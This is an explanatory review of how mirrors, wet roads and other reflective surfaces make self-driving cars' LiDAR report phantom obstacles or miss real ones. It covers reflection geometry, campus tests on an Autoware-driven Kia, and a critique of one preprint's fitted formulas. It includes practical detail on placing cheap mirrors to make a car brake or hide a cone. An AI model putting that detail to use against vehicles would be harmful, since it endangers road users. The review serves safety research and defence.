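# Reflective objects on roads and the perception of self-driving vehicles

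## How self-driving vehicles sense the road, and why reflective surfaces cause trouble

Self-driving vehicles rely on sensors whose measurements depend on how the surfaces around the road reflect light and radio waves. Most surfaces cause no difficulty, but a mirror, a shop window, a wet road or a sheet of shiny film can make the vehicle's software detect an obstacle that isn't there or miss one that is. Researchers have studied this problem mostly for LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance by timing how long its laser pulses take to bounce back.

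For *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) fitted a Kia Soul with a roof-mounted LiDAR and Autoware, an open-source driving program. They placed mirror tiles near a corner and sent the car round it at 8 km/h with a safety driver on board. The car began to turn, then braked and stopped partway round with nothing in front of it. According to Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues (2026), in *MirrorGuard*, it had stopped for its own reflection. A figure caption in the earlier paper describes the reflected object as a roadside structure instead, but three of the five researchers behind *MirrorGuard* also worked on the first test, so their account is probably right.

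All the car's equipment was working normally, but the obstacle was a phantom, an object that appears in the sensor data where nothing stands.

### What each sensor measures

A LiDAR fires short pulses of near-infrared laser light and waits for the echo. The distance to whatever the pulse hit is

d = c × t / 2

where c is the speed of light and t is the time between firing and detection. The division by two is there because the light covers the distance twice. An echo that arrives after 100 nanoseconds has travelled 30 metres, so the surface is 15 metres away. The sensor also registers the direction in which it fired, which turns each echo into a point with a distance, a direction and a brightness. Such a point is a return, and all the returns of one scan, placed in three dimensions, form a point cloud. The LiDAR on the Kia had 128 vertical channels and scanned the full circle ten times a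 second. Guesmi and Shafique (2024), in *Navigating Threats*, a survey of physical attacks on LiDAR, write that a single sensor can capture millions of points per second and that current types detect objects more than 200 metres away.

The formula is correct only if the pulse travels straight to an object and straight back, because the travel time gives the length of the light's path but not its shape. Suppose a pulse hits a mirror 6 metres away, reflects towards a parked car 4 metres from the mirror, and returns by the same route. The light has travelled 20 metres, so the formula gives a distance of 10 metres. The LiDAR places a point at that distance in the direction it fired, which is 4 metres behind the mirror, where the road may be empty.

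The LiDAR maker Velodyne warns engineers that its sensor cannot detect a change in the beam's direction, so the data appear behind the mirror. Velodyne does not class this as a sensing error, because an engineer who has mounted a mirror on purpose, for instance to point some of the beams downwards, can enter its angle in the software and correct the points. This correction does not work for other mirrors that a car encounters, because their angles are unknown.

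A camera records the light that reaches its lens from sources such as the sun, street lamps or the car's own headlights, and emits no signal itself. It produces a flat image rich in colour and texture, from which the software has to estimate depth. Guesmi and Shafique consider this the main weakness of cameras for locating objects in space.

Like LiDAR, radar measures distance by the delay of an echo, but it sends out radio waves instead of light. The shift in the echo's frequency shows how fast an object is approaching or receding. Most car radars operate at around 77 GHz, with waves about 4 millimetres long, roughly four thousand times the wavelength of LiDAR light, so their picture of the scene is much coarser. Darkness and fog have little effect on it. The straight-path assumption applies to radar too.

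Highly automated vehicles generally combine data from several kinds of sensor into one account of the scene, a technique called sensor fusion. According to Guesmi and Shafique, it is based on the assumption that at least one sensor will be reliable under most conditions. In the Kia, the main object-recognition model used only LiDAR data.

### Three kinds of reflection

Dry asphalt, concrete, cloth and matt paint are rough on the scale of a wavelength of light, so they scatter light in many directions, which is called diffuse reflection. A little of a laser pulse returns to the LiDAR from almost any angle, and a camera can see the same patch of road from wherever it is. LiDAR depends on most surfaces reflecting light this way.

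Specular, or mirror-like, reflection sends a beam off a smooth surface in one direction, at the same angle at which it came in. Glass and glossy car bodies reflect this way, and so do wet roads, where a film of water fills in the roughness of the asphalt. The LiDAR's reading then depends on where the beam goes next. If the beam meets nothing within range, there is no return, and the point cloud has a gap. If it hits a diffuse surface, part of the light can travel back by way of the mirror and produce a point in the wrong place. The MIT Media Lab points out that a laser pointer aimed at a mirror makes a bright spot on another surface in the room, which shows the first half of this path. The mirror itself gives a strong echo only when the beam strikes it nearly head-on. Cameras have a different problem, because a mirror shows an image of something else, perhaps a second car or a piece of sky,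 and headlights cover a wet road at night in streaks.

A retroreflector sends light arriving from a range of directions back towards its source. Road signs and safety vests are everyday examples. According to the US Federal Highway Administration, sign sheeting contains tiny beads or prisms that return headlamp light towards the driver. *Performance of retroreflective road equipment* (2012) states that the returned beam spreads 2 to 3 degrees either side of its centre, compared with 90 degrees for ordinary reflection. The beam therefore covers a solid angle on the order of 1,000 times smaller, and its light is proportionally more intense.

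A LiDAR's receiver sits right beside its laser, much as a driver's eyes sit fairly close to the headlights, so a retroreflective road sign should return an unusually strong echo. Yahia and colleagues remark in passing that such a sign can produce sparse LiDAR returns, but they offer no measurements, and the optics suggest the opposite. The measured distance is still correct, because the light travels straight to the sign and back. To a camera, a retroreflective sign is brilliant when the car's headlights are on it and looks more or less like ordinary paint by day.

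A surface that is rough to light can be smooth to radar, because roughness depends on wavelength. Bumps that scatter light can be far too small to affect a 4-millimetre radar wave, so a matt-painted metal panel, which is diffuse for a camera or LiDAR, is close to a mirror for radar. The beads in sign sheeting are a fraction of a millimetre across, too small to reflect a radar wave back towards its source, so radar mostly detects the metal plate behind the sheeting. These conclusions are inferred from wavelength, and measurements are needed to show how a given car radar responds to a given surface.

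### From one return to the brake

The driving stack is the software that turns sensor data into driving. Guesmi and Shafique divide it into perception, which identifies what is around the vehicle; localisation, which determines where the vehicle is; planning; and control, which operates the steering, throttle and brakes.

The false return enters the point cloud alongside the genuine ones, and nothing distinguishes it from them. Bouferroum and colleagues stress that it is a real measurement of the sensor's own pulse, with an accurate time. The software treats it as a solid point in space and uses it in two ways.

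The detector is the model that finds and labels objects in sensor data. LiDAR detectors usually group the points into small three-dimensional cells, or flatten them into a view from above, then search for patterns learned from examples. They output a list of boxes, each with a label such as "car" or "pedestrian" and a confidence score. In the mirror tests, the detector labeled a dense phantom as a vehicle and a sparse one as "unknown".

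An occupancy grid is a map of the vehicle's surroundings, divided into cells marked free or occupied. The mapping software marks a cell as occupied when sensor returns fall in it, even if the object has not been identified. Because the software adds up evidence over several scans, a phantom object that persists becomes more firmly established in the map.

Next, the planner decides whether the car should stop. The Autoware Foundation's *Obstacle Stop Planner*, the documentation of one Autoware component, says that the planner inserts a stopping point into the planned path when a static point cloud lies on that path, whether or not the system has recognized an object. A newer component, which the Autoware Foundation also documents, stops for either a detected obstacle or a point cloud. Once the car is nearly at rest, this component keeps the earlier stopping point if the obstacle's measured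 position has shifted only a little, so that noise in the detections doesn't make the car creep forward. The same rule would presumably hold a car in place before a phantom that jitters slightly from scan to scan. The control system then converts the stopping point into brake pressure.

So a cluster of points can stop the car even if the detector can't identify it. This is useful because a detector recognises only the kinds of object in its training data, and roads also have fallen ladders, mattresses and pieces of exhaust on them. A planner that braked only for recognised objects would drive into these. Autoware's developers have considered going further. *Protective area checker using LiDAR*, a proposal on the Open Robotics forum, describes an emergency stop that LiDAR points would trigger without any advanced recognition, after the software has removed noise and the ground. It would cover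 the space the vehicle is about to pass through in the next half-second to a second, which is one or two metres at 8 km/h. The argument for it is that an emergency stop should depend on as short and simple a chain of software as possible, which seems right.

This caution also makes the vehicle treat phantoms the same way as real obstacles such as ladders. In one run, the Kia came to a complete stop for an object that the detector had labelled only as unknown. A better detector would not have helped much, which is why Bouferroum and colleagues argue that false returns must be removed from the point cloud before it reaches the detector or the grid.

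It is unclear how far this applies to other vehicles. Yahia and colleagues name an older generation of the software, Autoware.AI, so their car's stopping rules may have differed in detail from those in the current documentation. Commercial robotaxi companies run their own software and mostly don't publish the equivalent rules. Software that checks LiDAR against cameras before braking might well react differently, but letting a camera overrule an obstacle detected by LiDAR creates another risk, because cameras can miss real obstacles in the dark.

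### Active and passive attacks

A glass façade can produce a false return by accident, but attackers can also deceive LiDAR deliberately. Until recently, most research on such deception concerned active attacks, in which the attacker emits their own signal. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks Against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) directed laser light at the LiDAR of a car moving at 60 km/h, from as far as 110 metres away, and report success rates of at least 96% in making objects disappear from the sensor's data.

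These attacks need special equipment and a line of sight to the sensor, and forging a convincing object also requires precise timing. Manufacturers have begun to respond to the attacks with some newer LiDARs that vary the timing of their pulses and give them a recognisable signature, which Bouferroum and colleagues say makes synchronised injection impractical.

A passive attack emits no signal and only changes how existing light or radio waves travel. The simplest example is a mirror by the road. It reflects the vehicle's own pulse, which carries the correct signature, so a defence that looks for foreign light cannot detect the attack. But a fixed mirror cannot track a car, and its effect depends on the route the car takes past it. The evidence is also more limited, since the mirror tests on the Kia took place at 8 km/h, far below the speed reached in the laser experiments.

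Yahia and colleagues sort the attacks by result. Object addition makes the vehicle perceive an object that isn't there, which is dangerous mainly because the vehicle may stop abruptly with traffic close behind. Object removal makes the vehicle miss a real object. In their example, a mirror deflects the laser beams away from a traffic cone and onto the ground. The returns look like ordinary road surface, so the occupancy grid shows free space where the cone is standing. Removal seems worse, since the vehicle may drive into the object it missed.

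### Mirrors as a mapping problem

Roboticists had encountered these problems earlier, indoors and without an attacker. In *Dealing with Laser Scanner Failure*, Yang and Wang (2008) drove a robot with a laser scanner and sixteen sonar sensors through rooms and corridors that contained mirrors and windows. Sometimes nearly all the laser beams came straight back from a corridor mirror, sometimes they were lost because the light had too far to travel, and sometimes they glanced off and came back from somewhere else. The resulting map showed nonexistent space and objects behind the mirror.

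The robot could still work out its own position quite well from such a map, since the mirror images were as stable as the real walls. But a robot that plans a route through the room in the mirror will hit the glass. To prevent this, Yang and Wang first kept two occupancy grids, one from the laser and one from the sonar, and marked a possible obstacle wherever the probability of occupation was below 5% in the laser grid and above 95% in the sonar grid. They also searched the laser scans for gaps where the objects seen beyond the gap, when reflected back across it, matched the real room. *On Solving Mirror Reflection in LIDAR Sensing* (Yang and Wang, 2011) developed this second idea into a method that detects and tracks mirrors from LiDAR data alone.

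Robot-mapping studies treated a mirror as an obstacle to put on the map, and the robot could keep scanning a scene that did not move. A car has less time, since it covers the last 20 metres to a roadside mirror in nine seconds at 8 km/h and in two or three seconds at ordinary town speeds.

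## What geometry predicts: false objects and missing returns

The position of a phantom in a flat mirror follows from the position and angle of the mirror and the position of the reflected object. Anyone with a plan of the scene can therefore work out in advance where the false points will fall, without knowing how the vehicle's software works.

### The path of one pulse

In the earlier example of a parked car reflected in a mirror, the pulse leaves the sensor straight ahead, meets the mirror after 6 metres, turns left and hits the car's side 3 metres further on. A little of the light returns by the same path. The round trip is 2 × (6 + 3) = 18 metres, which takes light 60 nanoseconds, so the LiDAR plots a point 9 metres straight ahead, 3 metres past the mirror. In general, Yahia and colleagues write, the measured distance is the distance from sensor to mirror plus the distance from mirror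 to object.

A person looking into the mirror from the sensor's position would see the car in the same spot. A flat mirror makes an object appear as far behind the glass as it really stands in front. Bouferroum and colleagues give the position as

p = q − 2((q − m₀) · n) n

Here q is the real point on the parked car, p is the phantom point, m₀ is any point on the mirror's surface, and n is the normal, an arrow of length one at right angles to that surface. The dot is the scalar product, which gives the distance from the real point to the mirror's plane. Moving the real point that distance along the normal brings it onto the plane, and moving it the same distance again brings it to the phantom's position on the far side.

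The example can serve as a check. Each position is given as metres ahead of the sensor and metres to its left, so the sensor is at (0, 0), the pulse meets the mirror at (6, 0) and the car's side is at (6, 3). The mirror must stand at 45 degrees to turn the pulse through a right angle, so its normal is (−0.707, 0.707). The scalar product is then 3 × 0.707 = 2.12 metres. Twice that distance along the normal is (−3, 3), and subtracting this from (6, 3) gives (9, 0), which is 9 metres straight ahead.

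The two methods agree because reflection preserves lengths. The phantom and the real car are the same distance from the point where the pulse hit the mirror, and by the law of equal angles, the phantom lies on the straight continuation of the outgoing beam.

For the same reason, the phantom of a car is the size of a car. It is reversed left to right, which makes little difference because cars are nearly symmetrical. The sensor's position does not appear in the formula, so the phantom of a parked car in a fixed mirror stays in one place on the map as the vehicle drives towards it, just as a real parked car would. A vehicle that drives towards its own reflection, as the Kia did, produces a moving phantom. The image approaches the mirror from the far side at the same speed as the vehicle and stops when the vehicle stops.

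*MirrorDrift* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026), a study of mirrors that disturb a robot's localisation, uses the same formula and adds an equivalent way to picture it, which is to reflect the sensor instead of the scene. This imaginary second sensor sits behind the mirror and scans through it as if it were a window. Whatever it can reach that way will appear in the real scan as a phantom.

They also tested the theory with a real mirror, 1.0 by 0.4 metres. From a scan taken without the mirror, they calculated what a scan with it should contain, then measured how far the calculated points lay from the real ones. They report a Chamfer distance, a measure of the average gap between two point clouds, of 0.028 metres. But their printed formula averages squared gaps, so if they applied it as printed, the typical gap was closer to 12 centimetres than 3. The comparison also seems to have covered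 the whole scan, most of which the mirror did not affect. Bouferroum and colleagues made a narrower check indoors and found that the measured returns around a phantom lay a median of 6 centimetres from the nearest calculated one. That error is small for an object the size of a car and suggests that the simple formula is good enough for clean, flat mirrors at short range.

Applying the same formula to the phantom gives the real point. *Detection and Utilization of Reflections in LiDAR Scans* (2024) describes a robot in a doorway that used this to map a wall outside its field of view. The robot found a reflective surface in the room and moved the points behind it to their real positions.

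### Outline, opacity and brightness

A beam can produce a phantom point only if it hits the mirror first. Viewed from the sensor, every phantom point therefore lies behind the mirror's outline, whatever the mirror reflects. If a straight line from the sensor to a point crosses the mirror's plane before reaching the point, and does so within the mirror's edges, the point may be a phantom. Otherwise the mirror cannot have produced it. In the example, the line to the phantom is 9 metres long and crosses the plane 6 metres from the sensor.

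Bouferroum and colleagues checked this on seven frames from one of the drives past the real mirror. All 1,343 returns their annotator marked as phantom lay within the outline of the board that carried the mirror. The check is not fully independent, because the annotator could see the board in the data and presumably expected the phantom to lie behind it.

The mirror's outline also limits how much of the phantom the LiDAR records. The Kia's LiDAR beams were roughly 0.36 degrees apart, so a mirror 60 centimetres wide, facing the sensor from 6 metres away, would catch about 16 beams across its width. At 12 metres it would catch half as many in each direction, and so a quarter as many points in total. A larger mirror shows more of the image without moving it, and the models that Yahia and colleagues fitted to their measurements are consistent with this.

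An opaque mirror also blocks everything behind it, so any real object there is missing from the scan. If the LiDAR plots a point beyond the mirror along a beam that hit the mirror, the point must come from a reflection, because the light cannot have passed through.

A mirror that hides a traffic cone can leave what looks like clear road instead of a gap, depending on what it reflects. In a clothes shop, a mirror that reaches the floor makes the floor seem to continue behind the glass. The formula predicts the same for an upright mirror on a level road. The mirror's normal is horizontal, so each phantom point has the same height as the real one, and the reflected road surface appears at road level.

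Window glass is harder to reason about because it lets some light through. The method in *Mapping with Reflection* (2019) uses a LiDAR that can record two echoes from one pulse, and it deliberately keeps the points from real objects behind a window. A point behind a shop window can come from a mannequin inside or from the reflection of a pedestrian on the pavement, and the rule about opaque mirrors cannot distinguish between them.

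The third constraint concerns the echo's brightness. The light reflects off the mirror twice, on the way out and on the way back, and loses some power each time. If the mirror's reflectance, the fraction of light it reflects, is 0.9, the echo keeps 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the power it would have had over an equally long path without a mirror. Both reflections happen at the same angle, so the factor is the square of the reflectance at that angle.

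The phantoms in the road recordings were far darker than this. Bouferroum and colleagues measured them at 0.14 to 0.17 times the brightness of other surfaces at a similar distance. If the mirror alone caused this, it would have to reflect only about 40% of the light at each pass, which is implausibly low for silvered glass. Most of the darkness probably came from the reflected car's glossy paint. Even a white car in one recording produced a phantom at only 0.135 times the background's brightness. The square of the mirror's reflectance gives the phantom's brightness relative to its source, but the source's brightness has to be measured.

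### When nothing comes back

A flat mirror on the ground has a different effect, reflecting the beam forward and upward. The LiDAR on the Kia sat about 2.2 metres above the road, so a beam that reaches the ground 10 metres ahead drops about 0.22 metres for every metre forward. Asphalt would scatter the beam, and the LiDAR would record a point on the road. On a level mirror, the normal points straight up, so the reflection reverses only the vertical part of the beam's motion. The beam continues forward and rises about 0.22 metres per metre.

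Seven metres past the mirror, the reflected beam is about 1.5 metres up, around the roof height of an ordinary car, and after 50 metres it is 11 metres up. If no lorry, tree or building is in the way, the point cloud has a mirror-shaped gap.

If the beam does hit something, the earlier formula applies. A wall 20 metres beyond the mirror would catch the beam at a height of 4.4 metres. The LiDAR would plot the echo along the original downward line, 30 metres ahead and 4.4 metres below the road. Software that discards points below ground would delete that point, again leaving a gap.

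Still water can have a similar effect. A Tech Briefs report on water detection for unmanned off-road vehicles describes a water surface as a horizontal mirror for light that arrives at a shallow angle. The vehicle in the report measured distance with a pair of cameras instead of a LiDAR. In one frame, distance data was missing where the water was. In the next, the data included the reflection of an object, which the software treated as confirmation of water.

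But water is a much weaker mirror than silvered glass. For the beam that lands 10 metres ahead, the standard equations for reflection at a water surface give a reflectance of about 27%. An echo that reflects off the puddle twice keeps only about 7% of its power. Much of the unreflected light enters the water, where it may scatter off the bottom and give a point near road level. Geometry alone is therefore not enough to predict whether a particular puddle will leave a gap.

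The LiDAR also samples the ground sparsely. Each downward beam traces a ring as the sensor turns, and the rings get farther apart with distance. For the Kia's sensor they would be about 30 centimetres apart at 10 metres and 1.2 metres apart at 20 metres. A small mirror can fall between two rings and have no effect. In *Invisible but Detected*, Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues laid mirror sheets on a road in front of a 64-channel LiDAR. At 11 and 12 metres the sheets lay between rings, so the researchers had nothing to measure.

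### Departures from the ideal mirror

The derivation assumes a perfectly flat mirror. If part of the mirror tilts by one degree, the reflected beam turns by two degrees and is 35 centimetres off course after 10 metres. In most of Kobayashi and colleagues' measurements, the sheet removed nearly all of the ground points, as the theory predicts. But at 13 metres it removed only 84%, and they suspect bumps in their handmade sheet were the cause. A curved mirror has a different normal at every point, so the formula applies to each small patch separately and the whole image is distorted.

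When a mirror turns about its own axis, the phantom turns about that axis through twice the angle. Nagata and colleagues give the phantom's shift between two scans as 2r sin(Δθ), where Δθ is the angle through which the mirror has turned. If r is the distance from the axis to the phantom point, 3 metres in the parked-car example, a one-degree turn moves that point by about 10 centimetres. A parked car would seem to creep, although neither the car nor its surroundings had moved.

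The theory also allows only one reflection on the way out and one on the way back, but light can bounce between several panes inside a glass structure. *GRAR* (2026), which describes a method for cleaning stationary laser scans of buildings, shows that the resulting points are sparse, distorted and misaligned. When the method used the formula to reflect these points back across the glass, many did not land near any real point. For glazed buildings, the simple formula may therefore explain only some of the false points.

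Finally, the calculation treats the beam as a line with no width. A real beam spreads, and at the mirror's edge part of it may reflect while the rest continues to something behind, so Bouferroum and colleagues warn that points near the edge are ambiguous. Yahia and colleagues found that the phantom's distance grew less than proportionally with the distance to the mirror, which they also attribute to beam spread. Ideal geometry can produce the same pattern, because the second leg of the path need not lengthen in proportion to the first.

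### From the points to the vehicle's decision

Within these limits, the theory implies that false points can appear only behind a reflective surface, within its outline and at the mirror image of something real. This rules out many worrying cases. A phantom affects the vehicle's planning mainly if it falls on the route ahead, and in one of the six scenes that Bouferroum and colleagues simulated, the phantom fell entirely outside the lane.

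Experiments are needed to find out whether the vehicle reacts, because the formula does not give the number of points a detector needs before it reports a car, or how long a phantom has to last before the planner brakes. The effects of gaps are even harder to predict, because they depend on what a detector has learned to associate with empty ground. In simulations by Kobayashi and colleagues, a patch of missing ground points 11 to 21 metres ahead led two detectors, PointPillars and SECOND-IoU, to report a car in nearly every frame, while a third, PointRCNN, never reported one.

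## Tests of mirrors on a research vehicle and in simulation

The Kia Soul that stopped for its own reflection was being tested on a university campus. Yahia and colleagues used mirrors to hide a real object from the car's LiDAR and to make it detect objects that weren't there, then let the car drive itself past the mirrors. They call this the first in-depth study of using mirrors to deceive a car's LiDAR. Most of what researchers know about how a complete driving stack responds to a mirror still comes from these drives.

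The paper appeared as a preprint in September 2025. A peer-reviewed version, with a new subtitle that begins "Systematic Vulnerability Analysis", followed at the 2026 USENIX Symposium on Vehicle Security and Privacy. Bouferroum and colleagues credit the 2026 version with some points that are not in the preprint, including that an existing defence, which looks for objects with an unusual share of bright returns, misses the phantom because the phantom is dark. They also credit it with the point that a countermeasure must check whether the points in a scan could have arrived through a single reflection. The set-ups, measurements and formulas below come from the preprint.

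The car used an Ouster OS1-128 LiDAR and the CenterPoint detector, which finds the centre of each object in the point cloud and then estimates the object's size and heading. The mirrors were flat, silver-backed glass and cost about 60 US dollars in total, although the study's project page, *Research Summary*, lists the cost as below 50. The researchers ran the tests in a closed car park and on the road beside it, in daylight and on dry ground, and kept the mirrors clean. They avoided windy days because the mirrors stood on stands. The car never went faster than about 8 km/h, the speed limit of the car park.

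### The cone behind the mirror

The car stood still for the removal tests. The researchers put a traffic cone, 50 centimetres tall and 29 centimetres wide at the base, on level ground 4 metres in front of it. They placed a 60-by-40-centimetre mirror between the sensor and the cone. They tested four mirror angles from 0 degrees, where the mirror faced the sensor, to 45 degrees. At each angle they made two ten-second recordings of about 100 scans each.

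The cone showed up as a compact cluster of points, but the cluster was absent at every angle once the mirror was in place. Autoware's occupancy grid marked the cone's position as occupied without the mirror and as free with it.

The mirror was opaque and hid the cone, as a sheet of plywood would have. The important result is that the grid contained no occupied cells for the mirror either. The LiDAR would have recorded plywood, and the car would have had an obstacle to stop for.

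The height of the sensor probably explains why. The LiDAR sat 2.2 metres above the ground, so its beams sloped downwards to the mirror. An upright mirror changes a beam's horizontal direction but not its downward slope. If the mirror was 5 metres from the sensor, a beam that hit it 60 centimetres above the ground was dropping by 32 centimetres per metre and would have reached the road less than 2 metres further on. Beams that hit lower down would have landed sooner. Most of the light therefore fell on asphalt close to the mirror, and the LiDAR plotted the echoes at road level behind the glass, where the asphalt's virtual image lay. Autoware's ground-finding software classified them as road. This would also explain why the angle made no difference, provided the researchers turned the mirror about an upright axis, which their description suggests but does not confirm.

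The result is clear, but it rests on eight recordings of one cone at one distance, made from a stationary car. A moving car scans the mirror from a new position each time, and the researchers did not test whether the cone would stay hidden as the car approached. They also never let the car drive itself towards the cone, and it would have reached the mirror first if they had. The test shows that a LiDAR and a mapping program can miss a mirror together with whatever is behind it, but it does not show a car hitting an obstacle because of a mirror.

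### Larger mirrors, denser phantoms

For the addition tests, the researchers fixed 30-centimetre square mirror tiles to an upright white board at the edge of a junction. They used two, four or six tiles and set them at 30, 45 or 60 degrees to the sensor's forward direction, for nine configurations in all. They list the largest area as 0.60 square metres, though six tiles cover only 0.54. A driver took the car towards the board from about 20 metres away at 8 km/h and then turned the corner.

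False points appeared behind the mirrors in all nine configurations. The researchers isolated them by aligning each scan with one taken from the same position without mirrors and keeping only the new points. At 30 degrees, the highest number of false points in a single scan rose from 25 with two tiles to over 400 with six.

Autoware's response changed with the density. It labelled the two-tile phantom as unknown with low confidence, the four-tile phantom as a car with 65% confidence, and the six-tile phantom as a car with 74% confidence. In the occupancy grid, the two-tile phantom was a thin line of occupied cells behind the mirrors, while the six-tile phantom covered an area about the size of a real vehicle.

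A confidence of 74% is the detector's score for one object in one scan, not the share of scans in which it reported a car. The preprint contains no count of how often the detector reported one.

### Late stops and early stops

The researchers then ran the full driving stack on a route around the corner, with six tiles on the board and a safety driver in the car. The car stopped at all three mirror angles, but in different places.

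At 30 degrees, the car had nearly completed the turn when the phantom appeared less than 3 metres away, according to *Research Summary*. The planner triggered an immediate stop, and the car braked with a jolt. At 45 degrees, the phantom appeared as the car was entering the curve, and the car slowed briefly, then stopped partway round. The phantom also flickered, its density and position changing from scan to scan. Yahia and colleagues warn that such flicker could make a car alternate between braking and driving on. At 60 degrees, the phantom appeared more than 5 metres away, before the turn had begun. The car stopped there for the phantom, which was labelled only as unknown.

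A late stop is more dangerous than an early one for drivers behind, because it is sudden. An early stop gives them more time, but the car is still standing in the road for no visible reason.

The preprint gives no figures for how hard the car braked, how long it stood still, or how many runs there were. The researchers write that the car stopped "in every successful attack" without saying how many attempts failed. *Research Summary* claims a success rate of 100%, but defines this as every mirror configuration causing a perception failure, which is a weaker claim than every self-driving run ending in a stop.

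There is also no report of a self-driving run past the same board with the mirrors covered, which would have been an easy way to check whether the car stopped because of the board itself. The board was a real object at the corner, and a cautious planner might conceivably have reacted to it. But the phantom is by far the most likely cause, because Autoware's display showed the phantom's box ahead of the car when it stopped.

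### Counting scans instead of picking them

Bouferroum and colleagues later obtained the recordings of the nine manual drives and examined them scan by scan. Their analysis provides the counts that the preprint lacks, but it is not a replication, because it uses the same data and the two teams overlap.

The team labelled the returns in 224 scans by hand. The phantom object was present in 216 of the scans, and they marked 21,837 returns as belonging to it, or about 100 per scan. They then ran CenterPoint on these scans, along with PointPillars, a detector that divides the point cloud into vertical columns. CenterPoint labelled the phantom a car in 13 of the 216 scans, or 6%, and PointPillars did so in 4. Both counts include every detection with a score above 0.35.

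The highest score CenterPoint gave the phantom was 0.705, about the same as its median score for the real objects in the recordings, but the phantom scored that high only occasionally and briefly. The 65% and 74% in the preprint are probably similar peaks. The two analyses may have used different versions of the detector, so their scores are not strictly comparable.

The 6% figure is low, but the same team found that the phantom could have made the car stop in 41 of 85 scans (48%). Both figures can be right because they measure different things.

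The researchers obtained the figure of 41 using Euclidean clustering, which groups points that lie close together without trying to identify them as a car or anything else. Autoware's tracker follows each group from one scan to the next as an obstacle, and the planner can stop for it with or without a label.

The two counts also cover different drives. The 216 scans come from all nine recordings, including those with only two or four tiles, while the 85 come from the three recordings with six. Even if all 13 "car" labels came from those three recordings, they would make up only 15% of the 85 scans. The difference between 15% and 48% must therefore come from the method.

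The 41 scans represent threatened stops, not actual ones. A person was steering, and the recordings contain no lane map or planned route. The researchers counted a scan if the phantom's track overlapped the strip of ground the car was about to cover, with a margin of 0.3 metres. A real planner might brake only if the obstacle persisted for several scans. But the phantom also filled an average of 9.8 cells of the occupancy grid per scan, and some planners use the grid as well. The count is a fair estimate of how often the phantom could have caused a problem.

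### How long the phantom lasts

A phantom that exists for two scans may never reach the planner, so its duration matters as much as its density. Yahia and colleagues found that each phantom appeared only within a certain range of distances between the sensor and the mirror. They fitted straight-line formulas to the near and far ends of this range:

d_min = −2.858 + 0.1389 θ − 0.3003 A

d_max = −0.946 + 0.1389 θ + 1.5390 A

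Here θ is the mirror's angle in degrees, A is its area in square metres, and the results are in metres. Subtracting the first line from the second cancels the angle and gives the width of the window, 1.912 + 1.839 A. For the largest mirror, listed as 0.60 square metres, the width is 3.0 metres.

Changing the angle shifts the range of distances at which the phantom should appear but does not widen it. For the largest mirror, the phantom should appear between 1.1 and 4.1 metres from the mirror at 30 degrees and between 5.3 and 8.3 metres at 60 degrees. These distances agree with the self-driving car's late stops at 30 degrees and early stops at 60 degrees.

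A car at 8 km/h covers 2.2 metres per second, so it crosses the window in 1.4 seconds. At ten scans a second, about 14 scans contain the phantom. Faster cars get fewer:

| Speed | Time in a 3.0-metre window | Scans |
|---|---|---|
| 8 km/h | 1.4 s | about 14 |
| 20 km/h | 0.5 s | about 5 |
| 30 km/h | 0.4 s | about 4 |
| 50 km/h | 0.2 s | about 2 |

These times assume a steady speed. A car that brakes stays in the window for longer, and if it stops inside, the phantom can remain in front of it. For example, a car might begin to brake 0.2 seconds after the phantom appears and then slow by 7 metres per second every second, roughly as in the researchers' simulation. From 8 km/h it would stop in less than a metre, well within the window. From 20 km/h it would need about 3.3 metres, and the phantom would vanish just before the car came to rest, so the car might lurch hard instead of stopping completely.

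The real phantoms seem to have lasted longer than the formula suggests. The three recordings with the largest mirror contain 85 of the scans that Bouferroum and colleagues examined, or about 28 per recording, and 28 scans take 2.8 seconds. This is twice the calculated time, so the calculated durations could be too short by a factor of two. At a steady 8 km/h, the car would have travelled about 6 metres in 2.8 seconds. Perhaps the driver slowed down for the corner, or the later team's hand labelling picked up faint phantoms at the edges of the window that the earlier automatic method missed.

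The same team's simulated drives gave results closer to the formula. On a straight road, the phantom appeared in 5 to 8 scans at 20 km/h and in 4 or 5 at 30 km/h. In two of the drives at 35 km/h it appeared in only 3, and Autoware's tracker reported it at most once in each of those drives. The simulation is not fully independent, because the researchers placed the mirror at distances where the earlier formulas predicted a phantom. But it supports the view that a fixed mirror of this size can affect a car for only a fraction of a second at ordinary town speeds.

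### Formulas that contradict the measurements

Yahia and colleagues also fitted formulas for the phantom's position and number of points, but the formulas have serious faults. This matters because the first simulation depends on the formulas and other researchers might reuse them.

The formula for the phantom's sideways offset is

X = 0.98 d tan(2θ) − 0.05

where d is the distance to the mirror. At 45 degrees, 2θ is 90 degrees, and the tangent of 90 degrees is undefined. At 30 degrees the tangent is 1.73, and at 60 degrees it is −1.73, so the formula places the phantom equally far out on opposite sides of the car. The researchers describe something else, an offset that grows as the angle goes from 30 to 60 degrees. They also report a perfect fit to a drive at 45 degrees, where their formula has no value. (Elsewhere in the preprint they write that the sideways shift was large at 30 degrees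 and minimal at 60, which contradicts their own description.) Whatever they fitted to the data, it can't have been the formula they printed.

Their formula for the phantom's distance from the sensor is

R = 1.02 d^0.88 (1 + 0.15 θ + 0.08 θ²)

with θ presumably in radians, because degrees would put the phantom hundreds of metres away. For a mirror 5 metres away at 45 degrees, it gives 4.9 metres. The phantom would then be in front of the mirror, which the geometry of reflection rules out.

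The number of points is supposed to follow

N = 2500 A^1.25 cos^3.5(θ) exp(−(d − 3)² / 4.5)

The last factor is a bell curve that peaks 3 metres from the mirror. The preprint also contains a table of point counts for three simulated configurations, and the formula does not reproduce it:

| Distance, angle, area | Points by the formula | Points in the preprint's table |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m, 30°, 0.18 m² | 142 | about 200 |
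| 5 m, 45°, 0.36 m² | 85 | about 55 |
| 7 m, 60°, 0.60 m² | 3 | about 25 |

Neither column agrees with the road tests in the first row. The researchers measured at most 25 points with the smallest mirror at 30 degrees, far below both 142 and 200. That configuration also lies half a metre beyond the far end of the window their formula gives for the smallest mirror, so no phantom should have appeared there.

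Part of the problem is that the peak is fixed at 3 metres. The researchers write that the best distance depends on the angle, but their published constants include only one distance. At 60 degrees, the phantom from the largest mirror should appear only as the car moves from 8.3 to 5.3 metres away. Over that stretch, the bell curve rises from almost zero to less than a third of its peak.

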